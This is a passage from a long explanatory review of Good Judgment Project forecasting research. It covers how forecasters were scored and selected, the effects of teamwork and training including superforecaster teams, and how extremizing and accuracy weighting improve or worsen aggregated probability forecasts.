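Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. If a is 2, a person whose ability is one unit above the difficulty is right 88% of the time, and a person one unit below it is right 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of ability. Himmelstein and colleagues adapted the model to probabilities and added a term for time, because forecasting becomes easier as a question's closing date approaches.

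With 80 closed questions in the volunteer season, predictions from this model explained 57% of the variation in people's later accuracy. A simpler statistical model with a correction for timing explained 41%, and adjusting only for question difficulty explained 34%. But the gaps between the methods almost vanished when the researchers used the records to weight people's forecasts in a crowd average. The table shows Brier scores on later questions.

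| How the researchers weighted forecasters | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| By test results alone | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| By past accuracy, adjusted for difficulty | 0.251 | 0.323 |
| By past accuracy, adjusted for difficulty and timing | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| By item response model | 0.238 | 0.324 |
| By item response model and test results | 0.236 | 0.325 |

Any reasonable measure of skill provided most of the benefit. The item response model could take an hour or more to run, while the simpler model with a correction for timing took seconds and did about as well.

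Atanasov and Himmelstein found an even stronger reason for caution in GJP's data. Ability estimates from an item response model were very stable (0.89 between halves), but their correlation with accuracy on other questions was only 0.22, compared with 0.74 for ordinary standardised Brier scores. They suggest that details such as the treatment of skipped questions and timing make a large difference, and that the model works best when most people answer most of the questions, which is rare in open tournaments.

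### Scoring people who choose their own questions

Forecasters in both tournaments could skip questions, which makes their raw averages misleading. Suppose Ann scores 0.08 on questions where the average score is 0.10, while Ben scores 0.45 on questions where the average is 0.60. Ann has the better (lower) raw score, but Ben beat his competitors by more.

Mellers and colleagues dealt with this by standardising the scores on each question, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation was 0.05 on Ann's questions and 0.30 on Ben's, Ann was 0.4 standard deviations better than average and Ben 0.5. Without the division, one very difficult question could outweigh many easy ones.

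GJP's leaderboard instead relied on its adjustment for skipped questions, which gave people a reason to answer only when they thought they knew more than the average forecaster. It also favoured those who answered a lot. Someone who beats the average by 0.10 on 20 out of 100 questions and skips the rest ends up 0.02 ahead overall, and so ranks below a less accurate forecaster who beats it by 0.05 on all 100. GJP's top 2% in the polls were therefore both accurate and active. That suited a tournament that needed fresh forecasts on every question, but an organisation that wants the best judgement on a few questions might prefer standardised scores.

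Neither method fully corrects for timing. A person who waits until the last week has more information than one who answers on the first day. Karvetski and colleagues compare each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts by other people on the same question, which adjusts for difficulty and timing together. (How well such corrections work is also part of the dispute over GJP's comparison of teams with individuals.)

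### How many scored questions selection needs

A short track record can help distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. After 25 questions had closed, and the average person had answered 15 of them, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. On the next 174 questions, the two groups were still 0.54 standard deviations apart on average. That is a large gap, since the standard deviation of people's overall average scores was only 0.29.

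A standard formula shows how reliability grows with the number of questions:

reliability = n ÷ (n + c)

Here n is the number of questions each person answers, and c is the number at which skill and luck contribute equally. The value of c depends on the people and the questions. GJP's correlation of 0.74 between halves of about 22 questions each implies that c is about 8. In the paid season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, people answered 55 questions on average, and their accuracy in the two halves of the season correlated at 0.54, which implies that c is about 23.

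| Questions answered by each person | Reliability, c = 8 | Reliability, c = 23 | Average skill of the top 2%, c = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 2.2 |

The last column gives lasting skill in standard deviations above the average. It would be 2.4 if the organisers knew everyone's skill exactly, so even in the less favourable case, selecting on 20 questions gives about two-thirds of the possible gain, and each further question adds less.

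Telling apart forecasters of nearly equal skill takes many more questions. Suppose two people compete to forecast the 64 matches of a men's football World Cup (the number played from 1998 to 2022). For simplicity, each match has a favourite with a 70% chance of winning. One forecaster always gives the true probability. The other is always off by 10 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

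On the 0-to-2 scale, the better forecaster beats the rival by an average of 0.02 per match. But the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.18 for a single match, or 0.023 for the average over 64 matches, so the rival will finish ahead about 19% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 230 matches. If the rival's errors were only 5 points, the rival would finish ahead a third of the time after 64 matches, and getting to 5% would take about 900.

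The best forecaster is even less likely to win in a larger field. Against ten rivals who each make independent 10-point errors, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would finish first only about 12% of the time. On average, two of the rivals would do better through luck. A contest of 64 matches can separate good forecasters from bad ones but is too short to identify the best. An organisation should therefore treat forecasters who score just above and just below the cutoff as tied.

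A longer record cannot remove every source of error. GJP's seasons had more than 100 questions, but the correlation between forecasters' scores in one season and the next was only about 0.4 in the polls. The formula predicts a much higher correlation for people who answered most of the questions. Skipped questions explain some of the shortfall, but people's effort and circumstances also change. An organisation that has scored its forecasters on 100 questions may therefore learn more from scoring them again the following year than from adding another 100 questions immediately.

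## What working in teams adds

GJP put ordinary volunteers into teams and, separately, put its best performers together in elite teams. Accounts of the project often merge these two changes. The project assigned the ordinary volunteers at random to work in teams or alone, so comparing the two groups is a fair test of teamwork. It chose the members of elite teams, called superforecasters, for their accuracy, and did not randomly assign any of them to work alone. An elite team's results therefore reflect both the benefits of teamwork and its members' abilities.

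### The arguments for independence and for discussion

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a coin game to separate information from noise as reasons why forecasts vary. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing more should say 25%, which scores 0.375 on average on the 0-to-2 scale. A second forecaster, who learns the result of the first toss, can say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, which scores 0.25 on average. A third hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first one, and also says 50% or 0%. This forecaster averages 0.50, worse than the first forecaster, because the variation in their forecasts is only noise.

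The case for independence is that averaging removes noise, provided forecasters don't all make the same mistake. If a hundred forecasters each rely on a different unrelated toss, about half say 50% and half say 0%, so their average is close to 25% and scores about 0.375. If a persuasive member convinces everyone that the same unrelated toss matters, all hundred give the same forecast and the average scores a worse 0.50.

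Discussion can help because it spreads information, which averaging cannot do. If one of the hundred forecasters has seen the real first toss, that person's forecast is only 1% of the average and hardly moves it. In a discussion, that person can tell the others, and the whole group can score 0.25.

Real groups often fail to share what they know. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) notes that groups tend to give most weight to information all their members already have. It also cites a 1996 review in which groups were more prone to bias than individuals in most experiments. One danger is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a group's desire to agree overrides its members' realistic judgement. Another is a cascade, in which the first person says 80%, the second agrees out of deference despite contrary evidence, and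 the third sees what look like two independent opinions. Some members may also do less work because they expect others to do it.

GJP's teams had some protection against these problems. They communicated only online, mostly under usernames, they had no appointed leader, and their members did not have to agree on a forecast.

### The randomized experiment

In 2014, Mellers and colleagues reported the results of the first two seasons. Some forecasters worked alone. Others, called crowd-belief forecasters, also worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. Team forecasters used a website to share news, explain their forecasts and criticise each other's reasoning. Teams had up to 25 members in Season 1 and up to 15 in Season 2, when the project dropped the crowd-belief condition.

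Within each of these groups, the project gave some people a 45-minute course in probability and others no training. The course taught them to consider how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Season 1 also included a course on imagining different scenarios, which helped less. Every team member, trained or not, received advice on working together, such as how to offer constructive criticism, so the experiment tested teamwork and this advice in combination.

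The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made at different stages, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Season 1** | | | |
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Crowd-belief, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Crowd-belief, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
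| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| **Season 2** | | | |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Team members were more accurate than people working alone in both seasons, and crowd-belief forecasters came in between. So seeing other people's numbers provided some of the benefit, mainly to people who had also taken the probability course. Medical Xpress (2015), a news site, put the teams' overall advantage at about 10%. The gain from training was similar; *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) estimated it at 6% to 11% a year. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy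 and colleagues, 2023) reported that teams kept their lead over independent forecasters in all four seasons.

The teams' lead grew as questions approached their end. In Season 2, averaged over trained and untrained people, it rose from 0.05 in the first week to 0.09 in the last, and it also grew in Season 1. This fits the idea that teammates helped each other by sharing news. The superforecasters' lead over ordinary trained teams instead fell from 0.15 in the first week to 0.09 later, so quick reactions to late news cannot be the only reason for it.

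In the last week of Season 2 questions, people working alone scored as well as someone who gave the right answer to every yes/no question a probability of about 65%. The equivalent probability was 72% for ordinary teams and 81% for superforecasters.

Teamwork did not help on every question. Many of the best forecasters misjudged the question about a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea. Trained teams scored 1.44 on it on average, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

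### Better individuals and better crowds

The experiment scored individuals, whereas GJP won the tournament with combined forecasts. A change that improves individual forecasts can still make the combined forecast worse if it makes people's errors more alike. Suppose discussion lowers each person's expected squared error by 20%, from 0.040 to 0.032, but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.7. The expected squared error of a 15-person average then rises from 0.0213 to 0.0230, according to the formula for averaging correlated errors.

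GJP's use of many separate teams reduced this risk. Season 2 began with more than 400 people in ordinary teams of at most 15, so there were at least 27 teams. If the members of one team talked each other into a mistake, their discussion would not influence the other teams.

Satopää and colleagues compared forecasts as they stood 30 days before each question's outcome, using a statistical model to divide the improvement from teamwork into less bias, more information and less noise. Among trained forecasters, the estimated bias was 0.42 for people working alone and 0.31 for team members, where zero means no bias and a positive number means overestimating the chance of change. These estimates are imprecise. More than half of the gain from teamwork came from less noise, as the 2023 review by Mellers and colleagues notes. Satopää also said, in remarks that the blog Commoncog quoted before the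 study was published, that teamwork had increased the information in people's forecasts and training had not.

Discussion seems to have spread information among team members, as its supporters expect. Averaging independent forecasts also reduces noise, however, so it might have produced part of the members' individual gains without any discussion. Individual scores improved by 10%, but teamwork may improve a combined forecast by less.

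There was little sign that discussion made people overconfident. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts from the first three seasons, leaving out superforecasters. They compared the probability each forecaster gave to the answer they considered most likely with how often such answers were right.

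| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Teamwork raised the share of correct answers by about two percentage points and confidence by less than one. Training worked mainly by lowering confidence. Together they almost eliminated overconfidence on average, although the difference in overconfidence between teams and individuals with the same training was not statistically significant. Forecasters in all four groups were still overconfident when they were absolutely certain. They expressed certainty in about 8% of their forecasts, and only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence.

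Moore and colleagues suspect that these teams avoided the usual problems because their members were strangers whose only shared purpose was accuracy. They did not have to get along, impress each other or work together on anything else. If so, colleagues who depend on one another's goodwill might not do as well. The experiment does not show which part of the collaboration helped.

### Putting the best forecasters together

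The superforecasters' teams were far more active than ordinary ones. In Season 2, their members answered an average of 95 questions each and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 61 questions and 1.6 forecasts in ordinary teams. Those averages imply roughly 740 forecasts per person over the season, against about 100. Part of the difference probably existed before promotion, since only active forecasters could qualify, and part may have come from having equally keen teammates.

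A proper test would have randomly assigned the top 2% to elite teams, ordinary teams or working alone. Horowitz and colleagues looked for the closest substitute in the existing data and used a method called regression discontinuity. Forecasters who narrowly qualified for promotion after Season 1 were about as good as those who narrowly missed it, so a sudden jump in Season 2 accuracy at the cutoff should reflect the effect of promotion. The researchers counted everyone who was invited, including people who declined, because those who accepted may have been more motivated.

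The jump at promotion was 0.265 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.035. A standard deviation here measures how much different people's scores vary on a single question, which is much more than their averages over many questions vary. Mellers and colleagues put the standard deviation of those averages at 0.29 of this unit in an earlier group of GJP forecasters, so promotion may have been worth about 0.9 standard deviations of people's average scores. That would offset much of the expected regression to the mean.

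Horowitz and colleagues interpret the jump as an effect of teamwork itself, but it measures the combined effect of everything that came with promotion, and only for people near the cutoff. Some of the people who missed the cutoff worked alone, but others worked in ordinary teams. Promotion also brought better teammates, a prestigious title and training that some of those who missed the cutoff lacked.

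Traders in the Season 4 elite market worked individually, yet their lead over the sub-elite market (20%) was about as large as the elite teams' lead over ordinary teams (23%). Most of the elite's advantage therefore seems to remain when they work without teams. The 23% comparison cannot show what teamwork adds in general, because both groups worked in teams.

The traders could still learn from one another through the market price. Some had also spent an earlier season in an elite team and may have kept habits from it. But the large majority were newly promoted, so earlier team experience is unlikely to explain most of the market's lead.

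### What successful teams discussed

Horowitz and colleagues also studied the explanations that forecasters posted with their predictions in Seasons 2 and 3. Members of elite teams wrote longer first explanations and returned to a question more often. Elite teams also spread the work more evenly. Their most prolific member typically wrote three to six times as many explanations as the average member. In ordinary teams, the most prolific member wrote at least eight times the average on about half of the questions, which in a team of 15 is more than half of the team's explanations.

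Teams in which more members commented on a typical question were more accurate, even after the researchers allowed for training and elite status. The relationship levelled off once about 40% of members commented. Mellers and colleagues also found correlations of about 0.2 between how many comments individual team members made and how accurate they were. Neither result proves that commenting more improves forecasts, because people who know more about a question may also comment more.

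Horowitz and colleagues analysed the content of the explanations with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One topic consisted of references to teammates, such as thanking them or following their lead. Others involved sharing sources or reasoning about probabilities. In one explanation, a forecaster had planned to skip a question about Turkish politics but answered it after reading a teammate's links, and added a reason of their own. In another, a forecaster used past price movements to estimate a 14% chance that a price would reach 105, compared this with the 10% implied by options trading, and asked teammates to criticise the calculation.

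In elite teams, forecasts tended to be more accurate when their explanations combined references to teammates with analysis, but not when they referred to teammates without analysis. This fits the worry that people may simply copy each other, but the effect was small for typical explanations. If a tenth of an explanation concerned teammates and another tenth shared information, the predicted improvement over an explanation with neither is only about 0.02 standard deviations. The result for reasoning about probabilities was borderline statistically significant, and ordinary teams did not show the pattern.

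### The dispute over question choice and timing

GJP's volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when, and timing alone could make a large difference to their scores. In Season 2, untrained people working alone scored 0.46 in the first week of a question and 0.26 in the last, a difference twice as large as any between teams and individuals with the same training. Standardised scores do not correct for differences in timing, or for people choosing questions they know more about than other forecasters do.

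A team member who skipped a question received the median score of the teammates who answered it, so it made sense to leave unfamiliar subjects to someone better informed. Team members did attempt fewer questions than people who worked alone.

*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the first two seasons with item response theory, which Himmelstein and colleagues had adapted to forecasting. The model separates a person's ability from strategic habits in choosing questions and timing forecasts. When the model controlled for these habits, the effects of teams and training on ability shrank, mostly disappeared or in some cases reversed. Superforecasters also differed from other forecasters in these habits, which makes it harder to identify what else made them better.

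In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that accurate forecasters must be skilled at choosing questions and timing their forecasts. Murmann and Beisemann also consider timing part of foresight, and object that Brier scores do not fully capture it. But their argument is a better defence of people who are right early than of people who wait for late news.

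Some of the earlier evidence weakens the objection about timing. The teams' advantage remained statistically significant when Mellers and colleagues controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question. Satopää and colleagues compared everyone's current forecasts on the same day before the outcome, and teamwork still helped. Neither analysis fully accounts for people choosing questions that suit them.

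Hauenstein and colleagues control for question choice, which would hide a real benefit of teamwork if working in a team teaches people to recognise which questions they can answer well. Their ability estimates may also be a poor guide to accuracy, as those from Atanasov and Himmelstein's item response model were.

Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but they may later have answered different questions, or the same questions at different times. This matters less to an organisation that lets forecasters choose their questions, since it can benefit from good choices. It matters more to one that assigns every question and wants an immediate answer, which needs to know whether teamwork helps when forecasters can't choose what to answer or when.

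Mellers has proposed settling the matter through an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree run a study together. Every participant would forecast every question within the same period, and the researchers would vary teamwork and training. The Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School lists the project as a funded proposal, but no results appear to have been published by December 2026. The proposal does not include elite teams, so its results would not show how much superforecasters gain from working with each other.

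## Extremizing and weighting

Teammates can share evidence before they forecast. When people work alone, each forecast reflects only part of what the group knows, so the average is usually too close to 50%. GJP corrected for this by extremizing, or moving the combined forecast towards 0% or 100% with a fixed formula. It also gave its most accurate forecasters far more weight than the rest. An organisation that does the same may not need to exclude weaker forecasters.

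### Why an average of honest forecasts is too cautious

Suppose there are two bags of red and blue balls. In the first bag 70% of the balls are red, and in the second 70% are blue. Someone tosses a coin to choose a bag. Three people each draw one ball from it, look at it in private and put it back. All three balls are red.

Each person should say there is a 70% chance that the coin picked the first bag, so the average of their forecasts is also 70%. But three red balls are much stronger evidence than one. They come up 34.3% of the time with the first bag (0.7³) and only 2.7% of the time with the second (0.3³), so the right probability is 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. The average is too low, even though nobody has made a mistake, because averaging does not add the three pieces of evidence together.

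Over many rounds of this game, one person's forecasts would have an average Brier score of 0.42 on the 0-to-2 scale. The average of three people's forecasts would score 0.375, and a forecast that combined their evidence correctly would score 0.315. Plain averaging achieves less than half the possible improvement.

Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute this effect to forecasters' awareness of their own ignorance. People are rightly unsure when they have seen only some of the evidence. The group as a whole has seen more, but taking the mean or median of their forecasts leaves each person's uncertainty in place.

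Their other reason is random error near the ends of the scale. If the evidence supports 95%, a forecaster can be at most 5 points too high but can easily be 20 points too low. Suppose five people with this evidence say 99%, 97%, 95%, 90% and 74%. Their average is 91%, but the median avoids this distortion and gives the correct 95%. Baron and colleagues found that one formula can roughly correct for both effects, but that it needs different settings for the median and the average.

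### The extremizing formula

GJP used the following formula, in which p is the average forecast and a sets the strength of the correction:

extremized forecast = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. Extremizing raises the odds to the power a, which is the same as multiplying their logarithm by a:

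log(new odds) = a × log(old odds)

If a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. Values above 1 move it away from 50%, and values below 1 move it towards 50%. A forecast of exactly 50% stays the same whatever the value of a.

In the bag game, setting a to 3 turns the average of 70% into the correct 93%, because there are three independent pieces of evidence. The correction also works when the evidence conflicts. If one of the three people draws a blue ball, the forecasts are 70%, 70% and 30%. The blue ball cancels out one of the red ones, so the correct forecast is 70%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log-odds) and multiplying by 3 gives exactly 70%. Averaging the probabilities first gives 57%, which the formula raises to 69%.

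Real forecasters' evidence overlaps a great deal, so GJP used much smaller values. The table shows their effect in Season 4.

| Average forecast | Elite teams (a = 1.32) | Ordinary teams (a = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 65% |
| 70% | 75% | 78% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% |

Moving a forecast from 70% to 78% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 74% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. An organisation can therefore use past questions to check whether extremizing helps.

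*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a version that averages log-odds. The researchers worked with forecasts from more than 1,300 people. Their formula has only one setting to estimate, which reduces the risk of overfitting to accidents of past questions that will not recur.

The amount of correction can also differ between groups of forecasters. In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) grouped GJP's forecasters by their self-rated expertise on each question and gave each group its own multiplier, b. If b is 0.8, the group's log-odds are on average 80% as large as they should be, and dividing them by 0.8 has the same effect as extremizing with a = 1.25. If b is above 1, the group is overconfident, and dividing by b moves its forecasts towards 50%.

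### Why people who share information need less correction

If all three people in the bag game look at the same ball, the right answer is 70%. If two look at one ball and the third looks at another, the right answer is 84%. All three forecasts are 70% in every case, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how far to extremize them.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) turned this idea into a general theory. In its model, there is a pool of small pieces of evidence, some for an event and some against, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees part of the pool and gives the correct probability based on that part. The ideal combined forecast is the one someone would make after seeing everything the forecasters had seen.

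If all N forecasters use the same amount of evidence, the typical correction is

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δ′))

Here δ is the share of the pool that each forecaster uses, λ is the proportion of that evidence that any two forecasters have in common, and δ′ is the share that the whole group uses. The result is a multiplier like a, but it applies to probits, which express probabilities as positions on a normal curve and behave much like log-odds.

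Suppose two forecasters each use 30% of the evidence. The typical multiplier is 2.6 if their evidence doesn't overlap, 1.5 if they share half of it, and 1 (no correction) if they share all of it. The theory implies that a group needs more extremizing if it is larger, more diverse or more expert, and less if its members collaborate or rely on the same sources. These are typical values, and the ideal correction on any particular question can be much larger or smaller, or even in the opposite direction.

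GJP's settings fit this theory, since the elite teams shared more information and needed a smaller exponent. But they are not a clean test of it, because superforecasters also knew more individually, which under the same theory calls for more extremizing, and the formula's other settings also differed between the two crowds.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) later used GJP's forecasts for a more direct test of the effect of sharing information. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, they built crowds of ten by mixing members of one team with people who had worked alone. They compared averages with a more complex method that estimates how much of the forecasters' disagreement comes from different information and usually extremizes the result. When almost all ten people came from the same team, this method did worse than a simple average of probits. Teammates had already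 shared most of what they knew, so their remaining disagreement was mostly random error, and the method treated some of that error as information.

### GJP's full procedure

GJP's formula began by discarding old forecasts and ended by extremizing. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues used data on 166 questions from the first two seasons. The median question attracted about 690 people, but at least half of all forecasters who answered a question did so only once, so an average of everyone's latest forecast would have included many that were weeks or months out of date.

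The formula then took a weighted average of the remaining forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues report that a person's weight depended most on their record of accuracy, and also rose with frequent updating, time spent on the website, and high scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. The weighted average then went into the extremizing formula.

| Season 4 setting | Ordinary teams | Elite teams |
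|---|---|---|
| Forecasts kept | Newest 20% | Newest 73% |
| Weight of the most accurate forecaster (median = 1) | About 16 | About 13 |
| Extremizing exponent, a | 1.5 | 1.32 |

For example, suppose five recent forecasts remain on a question. The most accurate forecaster says 85%, and four people of median accuracy say 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The plain average is 67%. Giving the first person a weight of 16 and each of the others a weight of 1 raises the average to 80.5%, and extremizing with a = 1.5 raises it to 89%.

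Any one person has less influence in a larger crowd. If 60 forecasts remained and the other 59 came from people of median accuracy, the most accurate forecaster would supply about a fifth of the total weight instead of four-fifths.

The researchers tuned these settings in the same order as the steps, using a statistical method that penalises large settings to limit overfitting. They also tried averaging log-odds instead of probabilities, which barely changed the elite teams' score, from 0.156 to 0.157.

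Extremizing also helped the elite market, whose prices were too moderate. Applying the elite teams' exponent of 1.32 to the market's prices improved its Brier score from 0.173 to 0.161. The best exponent in hindsight, 1.75, would have lowered it to 0.158. Choosing the exponent from the previous season's market data also gave 1.32, so an exponent chosen in advance achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain.

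The improvement came with some extra risk. The standard deviation of the market's scores across questions rose from 0.242 to 0.273, because more extreme forecasts score better when they are right and worse when they are wrong. This may matter more to a user who depends on a few important forecasts than to one who makes many small decisions.

### Bias, information and noise

The earlier study of bias, information and noise by Satopää and colleagues helps explain what each step of the formula contributes. In their model, an event happens if Z*, the sum of all relevant signals, is positive. They scale Z* to have a variance of 1. A forecaster bases a probability on Z, an imperfect version of Z*.

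- Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*.
- Information is the covariance of Z with Z*. It is 0 for someone who knows nothing relevant and 1 for someone who knows everything.
- Noise is the variance of Z that remains after subtracting this covariance.

The researchers applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question's outcome. They estimated information at 0.32 and noise at 1.02 for untrained people working alone, compared with 0.60 and 0.28 for superforecasters on the same questions. Removing all noise would have cut an ordinary forecaster's Brier score by roughly half, about twice the gain from removing all bias or from supplying all the missing information.

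The model also explains why GJP's averages needed extremizing even though most of its forecasters were slightly overconfident as individuals. Noise can make an individual's forecasts more extreme than the evidence justifies. Averaging cancels much of that noise, leaving mainly the caution of people who each have only some of the relevant information.

Satopää and colleagues (2022) used the model to compare ways of combining forecasts. A plain average of untrained people's forecasts improved on the typical individual by about 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. Averaging gained 0.07 by reducing noise but lost 0.02 by increasing bias and discarding some information. Averaging probits avoided almost all of that 0.02 loss and needed no past data. Enlarging the crowd from 5 to 75 people improved the plain average only slightly more, again mainly by reducing noise.

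They then added the three parts of GJP's approach (extremizing, discarding old forecasts, and weighting people), first separately and then in every combination. When all three were combined, extremizing, in a slightly more flexible form, accounted for nearly all of the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information. Discarding old forecasts and weighting people reduced noise by about the same amount. Surprisingly, extremizing alone did about as well as any combination that included it.

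This does not show that weighting by accuracy is unnecessary, because the study limited how much a person's record could count. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.10 could get at most 1.2 times the accuracy weight of someone who scored 0.25, whereas GJP's best forecaster got about 16 times the median weight. When Dana and colleagues used a formula closer to GJP's, weighting by accuracy helped much more than extremizing did. The order in which researchers add the steps also matters, because two steps can partly correct the same error.

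For superforecasters, simple averaging was almost always enough. Satopää and colleagues found no significant differences among the methods that work without past data, and methods tuned on past results did better only shortly before a question resolved. The researchers conclude that superforecasters' disagreements were mostly noise and that the teams had probably held back very little information.

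Complex methods would be safer if they could distinguish useful disagreement from noise. Satopää and colleagues suggest looking for clues in forecasters' written explanations. The language-model ratings that Karvetski and colleagues published in 2026 are a step in that direction, and could help weight people who have no track record yet. But those ratings measure how well someone reasons, not whether they know something the rest of the crowd doesn't.

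### Dropping weaker forecasters or giving them less weight

Leaving a forecaster out is the same as giving them a weight of zero, so an organisation that knew the ideal weights would never do worse by keeping everyone in the pool. In practice it has to estimate the weights from limited records, and a mistake can give weight to poor forecasts that would otherwise have been left out.

In Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*, Atanasov describes GJP's approach as amplifying the more skilled forecasters and lowering "the voices of the less skilled". This approach may be as accurate as an elite group, since the superforecasters' market in Season 4 was not significantly more accurate than a formula that combined the forecasts of everyone in GJP's polls, including superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler find this unsurprising because formulas have generally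 done little to improve superforecasters' accuracy.

This comparison is encouraging for weighting, but it is not strong evidence that selection is unnecessary. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler do not give the two scores. If they used the market's ordinary prices, only the pool had the advantage of extremizing. The elite team polls would also have been harder to beat than the market. Most importantly, the pool could give most of its weight to the superforecasters, so its success does not show that they are unnecessary.

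Whether weaker forecasters add anything depends on how similar their mistakes are to the elite's. In the earlier example of twelve elite judges and 400 ordinary ones, the expected squared errors of the two groups' averages were about 0.0127 and 0.0201. If the covariance between the errors of the two averages is 0.010, the best mix gives the ordinary crowd 21% of the weight and has an expected squared error of 0.0121, about 4% lower than the elite average alone. If the covariance is 0.0127 or more, the ordinary crowd should get no weight.

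Weighting forecasters by track record improved forecasts in GJP and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition but not on Budescu and Chen's public website, where most of the gain from their contribution measure came from dropping some forecasters.

Cost may matter more than these differences in accuracy. A forecast with a weight of 0.1 takes as much time to make as one with a weight of 10, so an organisation that pays for each judgement has good reason to ask only the best forecasters. An organisation with many unpaid volunteers can keep them all at low weight. This gives newcomers a chance to build a record and gain influence, and it lets the organisation notice when a top forecaster's accuracy declines.

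Weighting also reduces the need for a sharp cutoff, because people just above and just below it can get similar weights. But weighting only changes how much people's existing forecasts count, so it cannot reproduce the other benefits of promotion to an elite group.

A weighted average still needs to be extremized. Satopää and Ungar (2015) showed that even with weighting, averaging does not combine the forecasters' separate information. If one person in the bag game gets 80% of the weight and the other two get 10% each, three forecasts of 70% still average 70%.

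### When extremizing makes forecasts worse

The clearest danger is that forecasters' evidence is less independent than the formula assumes. If all three people in the bag game have seen the same ball, 70% is correct, and extremizing with a = 3 raises it to 93%. The expected Brier score then worsens from 0.42 to 0.52, which is worse than the 0.50 from always saying 50%. The same thing can happen when many people rely on one news report or one persuasive colleague, because extremizing then adds confidence to what may be a shared mistake.

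Extremizing also makes forecasts worse when the average is already overconfident. Suppose a group's average forecast is 90% for events that happen only 80% of the time. An exponent of 1.5 moves the forecast to 96% and worsens the expected score from 0.34 to 0.37, whereas an exponent below 1 would improve it.

Even superforecasters' predictions may sometimes need to be made less extreme. Satopää and colleagues (2021) found that during roughly the last ten days of a question, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because they underestimated the probability of change. Extremizing would push such low probabilities even closer to zero. The researchers suspect that some superforecasters forecast 0% to gain a small advantage on the leaderboard, even though a week remained in which something could still happen.

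Another problem is that GJP's formula always moves forecasts away from 50%, which is the right reference point only if an event is as likely as not before anyone looks at the evidence. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* and *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* recommend moving forecasts away from the base rate or another prior probability instead.

Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two people with independent evidence each raise their estimate to 30%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 3.9, so the two together justify a forecast of 62%. GJP's formula with a = 1.5 would instead lower their average forecast from 30% to 22%.

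This matters for GJP's own questions because only about a fifth of the yes/no questions in the 2021 study ended in a change from the status quo. The formula probably worked anyway because most forecasters overestimated the chance of change. Moving low forecasts closer to zero corrected some of that bias, as the 2022 study also found, especially when the outcome was still far off. A crowd without this bias might gain less from the formula or lose accuracy.

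*Extremizing and Antiextremizing* also shows how often the opposite correction might be appropriate. Its formulas made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened much more often when forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate, a split that suggests the forecasters' evidence pointed in different directions.

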